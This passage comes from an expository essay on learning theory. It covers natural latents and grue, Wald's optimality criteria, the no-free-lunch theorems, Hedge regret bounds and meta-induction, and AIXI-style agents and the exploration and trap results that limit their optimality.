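Longer batches do not remove the half bit in the last row. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains that a second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which provides ½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit of information however much data there already was. But as the batches grow, the half bit becomes smaller relative to the information they share, which is about 8.9 bits when each has a million flips.

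### How exact can a natural latent be?

The trade-off between the two errors also arises beyond the coin example. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) relates it to two older measures of what Alice's observation X₁ and Bob's observation X₂ have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure, from 1973, is the entropy of the largest variable that Alice and Bob can each compute with certainty from their own observation. Aaron Wyner's, from 1975, is the least information a variable must contain to explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The information X₁ and X₂ share is always at least the first measure and at most the second. A natural latent exists exactly when all three quantities are equal.

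A little noise makes the three measures differ. If Alice and Bob receive the same random bit, all three equal 1. If Bob's bit is instead replaced by a fresh coin toss 1% of the time, their mutual information is still 0.955 bits. But every combination of the two bits is now possible, so the only function that Alice and Bob can each compute from their own bit and be certain to agree on is a constant. The Gács–Körner measure therefore falls to 0, and no exact natural latent exists.

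A natural latent variable must explain the dependence between two observations and be recoverable from either one alone. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives the full trade-off between these conditions for observations that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the latent variable explains all of the dependence, at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of information about it cannot be recovered from one of the observations. This minimum is 0.29 bits for ρ = 0.5 and 0.46 bits for ρ = 0.9. It approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but is 0 when the observations are identical. If some error is allowed in both conditions, the larger error can be reduced to about 0.21 bits for ρ close to 1, but no further, so naturalness in this sense is usually a matter of degree.

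These results allow Λ to contain randomness of its own, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem uses latents that each part nearly determines. They had announced a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of the first kind exists, one of the second kind does too. A note in the online version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw. A new proof was announced about a year later, but after the first failure it seems sensible to wait until others have checked it.

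The theorem on translation also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that their latents can differ greatly if they only nearly agree. Suppose a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it is noise, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being a copy. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other, a small amount for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

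One commenter on that post doubted that this is a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole subject. Wentworth and Lorell considered using a different measure of closeness or adding a requirement to the definition. They also proved a bound, which they called mediocre, for latents constructed in one particular way. According to the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the 2025 theorem still does not cover approximate agreement.

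### Natural latents and grue

Grue is a harder case than the channel, because Alice and Bob can agree on every observation before t and still disagree completely about later ones. Suppose all they know about a mine is that its stones follow one of two patterns. Let X₁ be the colour of a stone first examined before t, and X₂ the colour of one first examined after t. Alice expects both to be green or both to be blue, with equal probability. In her model the shared colour is a natural latent, since it can be determined from either stone and nothing else connects the two. Bob expects both to be grue or both to be bleen. In his model, whether the stones are grue or bleen is a natural latent for the same reason.

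The definition therefore excludes grue only for someone who already expects stones to keep the same colour after t, and Goodman's question was whether to expect this. The theorem on translation doesn't help, because Alice and Bob disagree about X₁ and X₂ taken together. Defenders can reply that natural latents were meant to show when agents who have come to make the same predictions must also have matching concepts, not to justify induction. The definition works well for that purpose, but it moves the choice between green and grue into the agents' predictions.

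Which natural latents exist also depends on how we divide the system into parts. The list of digits is a natural latent if we divide the two printed lists by copy, but if we put the first page of both copies in one part and the second page of both in the other, the parts have nothing in common and the only natural latent is trivial. In the discussion of the earlier *Natural Latents* post, one participant replied that we are not free to divide the world as we like. Causes act locally, and an agent's senses and limbs occupy particular places, so small regions of space and time are the obvious parts to start from. This seems right for the gas, and it would rule out the division by page if the copies were in different cities. It's less clear how it would apply to a concept such as "swan", whose instances are scattered across the world.

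Wentworth and Lorell faced a similar problem with "red". The colour of a marker may be a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the colour of a car over the car's parts, but this does not make them the same colour. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), which grew out of this problem, proves that a suitably robust natural latent over a mixture of several probability distributions is also natural over each of them. Wentworth and Lorell left the application to colour for later.

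Robert Adragna has objected that there may also be too many natural latents. In a collection of 20 dogs, "dog" might be one, but each of the more than a million subsets could have its own, such as whatever three-legged dogs with grey fur have in common. The usual reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, and that agents have more reason to learn those. This is a plausible way to rank latents, but it requires another set of weights, which the two conditions in the definition do not supply.

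## What does it mean for a learner to be optimal?

A learner that has a vocabulary, a class of hypotheses and some data still needs a method for drawing conclusions, and choosing the best method requires a definition of "best". The statistician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) gave three definitions that are still standard. They apply to rules that turn data into a decision, such as an estimate. Let R(θ, d) be the *expected loss* of rule d when the true state of the world is θ, meaning its loss averaged over the data that θ might produce.

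- A rule is *admissible* if no rival has an expected loss at least as low in every state and lower in some state.
- A rule is *minimax* if no rival has a lower expected loss in its own worst state.
- A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior π if no rival has a lower average loss Σ π(θ)R(θ, d), where the sum is over all states.

### Three ways to estimate a coin's bias

Suppose a statistician sees X heads in 100 coin flips and has to estimate p, the coin's probability of landing heads. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and p. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency X/100, whose expected loss is p(1 − p)/100. The table compares it with three other rules.

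| Estimate | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.1 | Worst loss | Average loss, all biases equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/100 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.00167 |
| (X + 1)/102 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 | 0.0024 | 0.00163 |
| (X + 5)/110 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.00207 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

For 100 tosses of a coin with probability p of heads, the minimax rule under squared-error loss estimates p as (X + 5)/110, where X is the number of heads. Its expected loss is the variance, 100p(1 − p)/110², plus the squared bias, (5 − 10p)²/110². The terms containing p cancel, which leaves 25/110², or about 0.0021, for every coin. The observed frequency, X/100, has a lower expected loss when p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. If all values of p are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal rule is (X + 1)/102.

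All four rules are admissible, including the one that ignores the data. To be at least as good as "always 0.5" for every coin, a rule would need zero loss at p = 0.5, so it would have to answer 0.5 after every possible result. Admissibility excludes some rules, such as using the frequency in only the first 50 flips, which has twice the loss of X/100 for every coin that can land either way. But it doesn't settle the choice between rules that are better for different coins. The optimal estimate therefore depends on whether we compare worst cases or averages and, for averages, on which prior we choose.

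The first three rules are cases of Carnap's formula from an earlier section, with λ equal to 0, 2 and 10 imaginary flips. The minimax rule uses √n imaginary flips for n real ones. A statistician who plans 10,000 flips would therefore add 100 imaginary flips instead of 10, although nothing about the coin has changed. This makes sense as protection against the worst case, but it would be odd as a description of someone's beliefs about the coin.

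### The complete class theorem

Suppose there are finitely many states, the learner may choose between rules at random, and the set of achievable combinations of expected losses is closed and bounded. Wald's *complete class theorem* then states that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Conversely, a Bayes-optimal rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability.

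With two states, one can see why by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses, R₁ and R₂, in those states. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. No achievable point lies below and to the left of an admissible one, so one can draw a line through the admissible point with the whole set on or above it. This line has an equation of the form πR₁ + (1 − π)R₂ = constant, where π is between 0 and 1 and is the required prior probability of the first state. For example, each of the gambler's two policies in the first section is Bayes-optimal for some priors.

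The theorem also holds for the coin, because the possible biases form a closed interval and each rule's expected loss varies continuously with the bias. If the unknown quantity can be any real number, some admissible rules are limits of Bayes-optimal rules without being Bayes-optimal themselves.

The prior that the theorem provides may be absurd, although the theorem is sometimes read as an argument for being a Bayesian. The observed frequency X/100 is Bayes-optimal only under priors that assign probability 1 to the coin always landing the same way, because any other prior gives an estimate above 0 after 100 tails in a row. The minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior concentrated around 0.5, where coins are hardest to estimate.

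### The no-free-lunch theorems

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, imply that all learners perform equally well on average if every possible problem gets equal weight, which might seem a neutral way to compare them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 methods, since a method must make a prediction for each of seven possible pasts. Every method is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and never in one. This is because, for any method, exactly one history produces each pattern of right and wrong predictions, and that history can be constructed day by day.

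For classification with two labels, suppose every way of labelling a finite set of inputs is equally likely. For every learner A and every training sample S that leaves out some inputs,

E[error of A(S) on the unseen inputs] = 1/2.

The labels the learner has seen are no evidence about the remaining ones, which are still independent fair coin tosses, as in the first section's example with 256 rules. The theorem covers only error on unseen inputs, whereas true risk also includes inputs the learner has seen. It also holds only for suitable measures of error. It fails for squared error if learners can predict probabilities, because predicting 1/2 everywhere gives a loss of 0.25 per input, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5.

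In Wald's terms, every learner is Bayes-optimal under this uniform prior. Every learner is also admissible, because if two learners have the same average over all problems, neither can do better on one problem without doing worse on another. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on withheld data. A scientist who picks the method that does *worst* on withheld data outperforms a scientist who uses cross-validation on "as many" problems as she underperforms him, if each problem is weighted by the size of the difference.

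The equal average performance of all learners is less alarming than it sounds, because the average assumes a uniform prior over problems. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that this prior describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world follows it. He adds that learners also perform equally if one averages over all priors instead of all problems.

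The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks Wolpert's second average is equivalent to the uniform prior, and he is right. If one averages evenly over *all* distributions on sequences, each sequence has the same expected probability by symmetry. But the example Schurz gives in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) doesn't show this. He considers a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of heads on one flip is 1/2. The probability of two heads in a row is then 1/3 instead of 1/4, and someone with this prior does learn from experience.

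### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting and has not done so. They still accept that every rule that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. This weaker claim needs no weighting, and Putnam's argument against computable predictors is one instance of it. Gordon Belot has shown that for some problems, under several definitions of success on infinite sequences, every computable method has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other cases too. By those definitions, no computable method is admissible.

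However, many standard methods take a second input, a *model*, which expresses the user's assumptions. For empirical risk minimisation the model is a hypothesis class, and for a Bayesian learner it is a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose judging such a method by how well it does with whatever model it is given. For a finite class H and n independent examples from one distribution, the expected true risk of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most √(ln |H| / 2n). With 1,024 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.06. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, has an expected risk within 0.06 of the worst rule in H. A simple form of cross-validation has a similar guarantee, so someone who trusts the model has a reason to prefer these methods to their opposites.

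These guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each labelled by a fair coin toss. Then all 1,024 rules almost certainly have a true risk within 0.003 of 1/2. Empirical risk minimisation still finds nearly the best rule, and the opposite method, which picks the rule with the highest empirical risk, still finds nearly the worst, but the two rules have almost the same true risk. The theorems average over all labellings, and the vast majority of labellings are like this.

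Wolpert objects that such guarantees hold the true labelling fixed and average over samples, although in practice people know the sample and not the labelling. Turning the guarantee into a claim about the expected error on unseen inputs, given the data actually seen, requires a prior over labellings. The objection is correct, and it is the usual disagreement between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. It limits what the guarantee means for a particular sample, but it does not make the method and its opposite equally reasonable.

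The model still needs a justification, which may rest on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that the theorems leave the problem of induction where Hume left it, rather than making it worse. They note that their account is harder to apply to deep learning, where the method is difficult to separate from the model.

### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

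The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation assumes that all the examples come independently from one distribution. One can drop this assumption by changing the comparison again. Suppose N *experts*, which may be people, programs or fixed rules, give advice in each of T rounds. Afterwards each expert i suffers a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1. The learner divides its trust among the experts in shares p_t(i) that add up to 1, and its loss ℓ_t is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by these shares. Its *regret* is

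Σ ℓ_t − min Σ ℓ_t(i),

where the sums are over all rounds and the minimum is over all experts. In other words, regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the expert who turns out to be best.

The *weighted-majority* method, in the general form known as *Hedge*, works as follows:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1, and choose a learning rate η.
2. In each round, set each expert's share to its weight divided by the total weight.
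3. When the losses appear, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and go on to the next round.

With η = 0.7, an expert with a loss of 1 keeps about half of its weight. If only the first of two experts is wrong in the first round, their shares of the total weight change from 1/2 each to about 1/3 and 2/3.

The bound on regret comes from following the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's total loss and L* that of the best expert. In each round, W is multiplied by the weighted average of e^(−ηℓ_t(i)). By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, this average is at most e^(−ηℓ_t + η²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, therefore, W is at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is also at least the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*). Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

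L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or about 0.01 per round.

Nothing in this proof concerns where the losses come from. The only probabilities in it are the learner's own shares, and each step holds for every possible list of losses, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the shares. This is possible because the standard of comparison gets worse along with the data. If every expert loses 1 in every round, the learner loses 10,000 and has no regret. (The comparison takes the losses as given, so it needs rethinking for agents whose actions change what happens later, the subject of the next section.)

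The learner needs to divide its trust among the experts. If it follows a single expert in each round and an opponent can predict which one, the opponent can make that expert lose 1 and the others nothing. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000, while the best of the ten experts has lost at most 1,000. The opponent can do this even to a learner that always follows the expert with the best record so far. If the learner can't mix the experts' advice, it can pick one expert at random, using the shares as probabilities, and the bound then applies to its expected loss.

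Hedge is also close to minimax for regret. If all the losses are tosses of a fair coin, every learner loses 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds, while the best of the ten experts loses about 77 less. So no learner can guarantee a regret below about 77. This is the no-free-lunch setting again, in which all learners have the same average regret, but they differ in how large their regret can become in other settings.

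### Schurz's justification of induction

Hume's problem is that past success supports induction only if one already trusts induction. Reichenbach claimed that induction succeeds if any method does. An obvious counterexample is an irregular world with a clairvoyant in it, who can predict events that induction can't. Reichenbach answered that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's record and start to copy the predictions, but he did not prove that any such strategy works (Bakshi, 2025, *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*).

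Schurz supplies the proof using regret bounds. His *meta-inductivist* treats every accessible prediction method as an expert, whether it is a statistical procedure or a clairvoyant, and predicts a weighted average of their predictions. If the loss is convex, the loss of this average prediction is at most the weighted average of the methods' losses, so a bound like Hedge's applies. In one version, the meta-inductivist adjusts the learning rate over time and doesn't need to know the number of rounds T in advance. With N methods, its regret per round is at most 1.77√(ln N / T), which is about 0.027 for 10 methods and 10,000 rounds and tends to 0 as T grows. This first step of the argument is purely mathematical. The second step uses the empirical claim that ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted better than their non-inductive rivals, and concludes that the meta-inductivist should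 rely on ordinary induction for now.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics and calls it one of several "free lunches" compatible with his theorems, which compare the average performance of methods taken separately. He doubts that it justifies what scientists do, since they consider few theories at a time and seldom switch between them. He also imagines a rival who does the opposite of the meta-inductivist, and observes that each does well under as many priors as the other. Schurz replies that the rival is just another method. Once the meta-inductivist can see the rival's predictions, it can add them to its pool and will do nearly as well as the rival wherever the rival does best.

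Schurz replies to the theorems themselves by pointing out that a uniform prior over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s gives a total probability of zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. For example, the worlds in which 60% of outcomes are 1s have a total probability of zero, although there are uncountably many of them. He sees no reason to rule these worlds out in advance. He concedes that meta-induction has some regret in the short run, but considers this acceptable in return for doing well in regular worlds and avoiding large losses in irregular ones. This reply seems sound for the first step, though the result is only as good as the methods in the pool.

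In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg objects that Schurz needs a definition of optimality that can deal with a pool to which people keep adding new methods. Schurz has a theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound suggests why this is the limit, since √(ln N / T) tends to 0 only if ln N grows more slowly than T.

### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

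Most of the published criticism concerns the first step, but some philosophers have questioned the second. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes that the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Sterkenburg had argued that the justification at most supports relying on ordinary induction now, not in general. In September 2025 Bakshi argued that it does not support relying on ordinary induction even now.

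The first problem Bakshi raises is how to identify the inductive methods that supposedly have a good record. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using John Norton's theory, in which background facts about each subject determine which inductions are good. But that theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. By Norton's standard, the inference was good because a known principle about crystals supported it. A meta-inductivist would have had no reason to favour it, because her way of inferring had no better record than its rivals at the time.

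The second problem is a version of grue. For any inductive method, there are others that have made the same predictions so far but will make different ones later. They all have the same record, so comparing records can't favour ordinary induction. Schurz would exclude such methods from the comparison because their Kolmogorov complexity is higher. Bakshi answers that favouring simple methods is itself an inductive assumption, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

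This objection seems right, and Hedge's predictions depend heavily on which methods are in the pool. Suppose every emerald so far has been green, and a pool contains one method that always predicts green and 999 that switch to blue, one on each of the next 999 days. All 1,000 have perfect records and equal weights, so 99.9% of the weight is on green for tomorrow. If all 999 switch tomorrow instead, 99.9% of the weight is on blue. The regret bound is the same for both pools. The bound limits how much the learner can lose by following the wrong methods, but someone has to choose the pool, just as someone has to choose a hypothesis class for empirical risk minimisation.

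The standard of success from the raven example, settling eventually on the right answer, does favour "green" without ranking methods by simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* applies it to a case where either all emeralds are green or they are all grue for some switching time t. Someone who projects "green" until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth in every case, but someone who always projects the next grue hypothesis that fits the evidence will never settle on the truth if all emeralds are green. The result is the same for speakers of the grue language, but for some other sets of possibilities the standard favours projecting "grue".

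## What does it mean for an agent to be optimal in an unknown world?

A learner that uses Hedge sees every expert's loss in every round, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and those actions also affect what it can do later. For example, a gambler who never plays one of two slot machines never learns its odds, and a gambler who loses all their money can't play again. Because of these differences, definitions of optimality that work for prediction often fail for agents.

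### AIXI and the measure it maximises

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for an environment about which it knows nothing except that it is computable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γ_k, such as 0.9^k, whose sum over all steps is finite. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is its expected discounted reward from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

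V(π, ν, h) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …] / (γ_t + γ_(t+1) + …).

AIXI follows the policy that maximises

Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h), where w(ν | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(h).

The sum is over all computable environments (strictly, all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and ν(h) is the probability that ν would produce the observations and rewards the agent has received, given the agent's past actions.

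Each part of the formula represents an informal idea. The factor ν(h) represents learning, because an environment loses weight when it predicts badly. The factor 2^(−K(ν)), the universal prior extended to environments that respond to actions, represents simplicity. Choosing the best policy represents planning, because a policy specifies what to do in every contingency, including after each possible result of an experiment.

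In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the form given by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the policy's value at the start. (The original definition covers a narrower class of environments and has no explicit discount.) If there were only two environments, with programs of 1 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2 and 1/8. A policy with values of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.3125, slightly more than the 0.3 of a policy with values of 0.4 and 0.8. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because it maximises this very sum. An argument that AIXI is optimal therefore needs some other standard.

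### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's first standard was *Pareto optimality*, which applies Wald's admissibility to agents, with environments in place of states and value in place of loss. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal and described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for optimality.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy does better than a policy π in some environment and no worse in any. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Because the class contains every computable environment, it includes one that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π there,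 which contradicts the assumption.

### A prior that experience never corrects

Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend entirely on the choice of universal machine. For any computable policy π, the *hell environment* behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after any other action. Suppose the hell environment and the usual mixture have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, for some small number ε. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so the ratio doesn't change. Departing from π has value at most ε/(1 + ε), because the hell environment then gives 0 and the usual mixture at most 1. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

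With ε = 0.01, AIXI departs from π only if it expects almost no reward from following it. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI earns 1/3 per bit by following it, less than it would by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine with this *dogmatic prior* needs only 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. For Solomonoff's predictor, 7 bits add about 2.4 to the bound on total squared error, which hardly matters in the long run. They matter a great deal for an agent because it never collects the evidence that would correct its prior.

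The measure of intelligence has the same problem. For any version of AIXI, there is another universal prior under which that version scores almost 0 while some other policies score almost 1. Müller tried and failed to find a natural machine, which would have given us a reason to reject such priors as contrived. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

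### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

A different standard requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible. Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets a version of this standard in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports. Orseau's main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

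Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example that one can picture as two slot machines. The first always pays 1/2. The second either never pays, or pays nothing before some unknown step i and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At step 0, the second machine pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first machine, so the agent should experiment.

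If the agent tries the second machine at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the machine will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 1/103 + (102/103) × 0.45, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failure at any step from 9 onwards is enough to make the agent give up permanently. If the second machine starts to pay after that, the agent earns 1/2 per step for ever when it could have earned 1. The agent still reasoned correctly, because further experiments had too low an expected value under its prior.

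### Three kinds of success in the limit

Let the *gap* at step t be the difference between the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's present position and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is asymptotically optimal in one of three senses if, in every environment of the class:

- *strong*: the gap tends to 0 with probability 1
- *in mean*: the expected gap tends to 0
- *weak*: the average gap over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1.

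Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the class of computable environments, at least when the discount is computable. Suppose one of two machines always pays 1/2, the other always pays 0, and the discount is 0.9. Starting a run of three plays on the second machine lowers the agent's value to at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal policy must stop making such runs after some step. In another computable environment, a run of three after that step makes the second machine pay 1 forever, so starting the run would be worth 0.73. The agent never discovers this, because its history is the same in both environments.

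This argument can fail for a policy that makes random choices. Suppose the agent plays the second machine with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. A run of three such plays starts at step t with probability about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent almost certainly makes infinitely many runs. The gap still tends to 0, because a policy's value is an average over choices the agent has yet to make, and the probability of playing the second machine tends to 0.

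Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions still listed the strong version as impossible. Four years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented an agent called Inq that achieves it in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become ever more far-sighted with age. Inq measures what it would learn from an experiment by how far the results would move its beliefs (their KL divergence from its present beliefs). It considers the most informative plan of every length m and takes the next step of such a plan with probability

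min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. For a one-step plan this is at most 1/2, and for a two-step plan at most 1/12. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue. If it committed itself to long experiments, its value would drop sharply infinitely often. Its prior contains only a finite amount of information to gain, so it explores less and less.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines, achieves optimality in mean. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of its discounted future, and then draws again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016),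 explains informally why this works. If the sampled environment predicts more reward than the true one can provide, the agent tests the prediction and discards the environment. An environment that predicts too little reward loses weight whenever the agent acts on a better guess and receives more than that environment predicted.

| Agent | When it explores | Asymptotic optimality in computable environments |
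|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When it expects the experiment to pay | None of the three |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | In random bursts, ever longer and rarer | Weak, if the environment is deterministic |
| BayesExp | In bursts, when it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws a mistaken environment | In mean |
| Inq | At random, more often when there is more to learn | Strong |

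These guarantees depend on the discount. If γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so some important experiments take as many steps as the agent has already taken. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal with this discount.

### Trying everything

All three definitions measure the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy from the agent's present position. If the agent has fallen into a *trap*, a state it can't leave and that brings lasting loss, the best policy from there does no better than the agent's own, and the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out in 2011. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that agents that meet the standard must keep taking the kind of risk that leads to traps.

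A strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying some plan, there would be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which trying the plan once more brings the maximal reward for ever. The agent would then not be optimal in every computable environment. If one of these plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving for ever is 0.

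According to the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent is therefore either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it no longer has recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. A person who could never again get hold of a pen or a rope would have lost many other abilities too. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent with such rewards would have no reason to explore further. But Cohen and colleagues report that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even without this assumption. A slightly weaker theorem covers weak optimality.

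The theorem concerns an infinite lifetime and doesn't establish how soon the agent comes to harm. It is still good evidence against asymptotic optimality as an explicatum for "optimal", because almost nobody would call an agent optimal for testing every cliff. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk, so Orseau's result that AIXI stops exploring may not reveal the defect it seemed to.

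They propose a more modest standard, in which a mentor does the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, usually acts on its own beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. However, this guarantee also measures performance from the agent's current position, so it doesn't rule out an early, fatal mistake. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

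### Regret, traps and passwords

Regret counts such mistakes because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning. In environment μ, the regret of π over T steps is

max E_μ[total reward of π′] − E_μ[total reward of π],

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent learns a class of environments in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than T in each of them. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling achieves this, under some conditions on the discount, if the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

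A pair of worlds described by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy shows that some such condition is unavoidable. In the first world, action A permanently leads to a reward of −1 per step and action B to +1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses A with probability p has an expected reward per step of 1 − 2p in the first world and 2p − 1 in the second, so its regret per step is 2p in the first and 2(1 − p) in the second. At least one of these is 1 or more, whatever p is. No learning method can help, because the agent can only find out which world it is in by taking an action it can't undo. A Bayes-optimal policy still exists for every prior, but it can't guarantee low regret in both worlds.

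Her second example has no traps. An agent types binary digits into a terminal that checks each group of n digits against a password. The terminal starts again after a wrong group and gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has entered the right one. This environment is simple in two ways: it takes only about n bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n steps. One might hope for a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the description length and the travel time, and more slowly than T. Slot mach

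 problems have bounds that depend in this way on the amount of information to be learned.

With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 passwords. In the same number of steps, the agent can try only 52,428 of them, so it has a 5% chance of finding the right one, and its expected regret is more than 990,000. A bound of n × n × √T would allow regret of only 20 × 20 × 1,024 = 409,600. Multiplying the bound by a constant wouldn't make it hold for larger n, because the time needed grows like 2^n, faster than any bound of this form. Kolmogorov complexity measures the password's length, but the task is hard because the agent can find the password only by brute force.

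Kosoy suggests treating not having the password as bad luck instead of ignorance, so that an agent is compared only with other agents that don't know it either. This requires a definition that separates an environment's structure from its arbitrary details, such as the password. Such definitions exist for strings, but for agents, a regret bound based on such a definition is still a research proposal.

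### Preparing for the worst environment in a set

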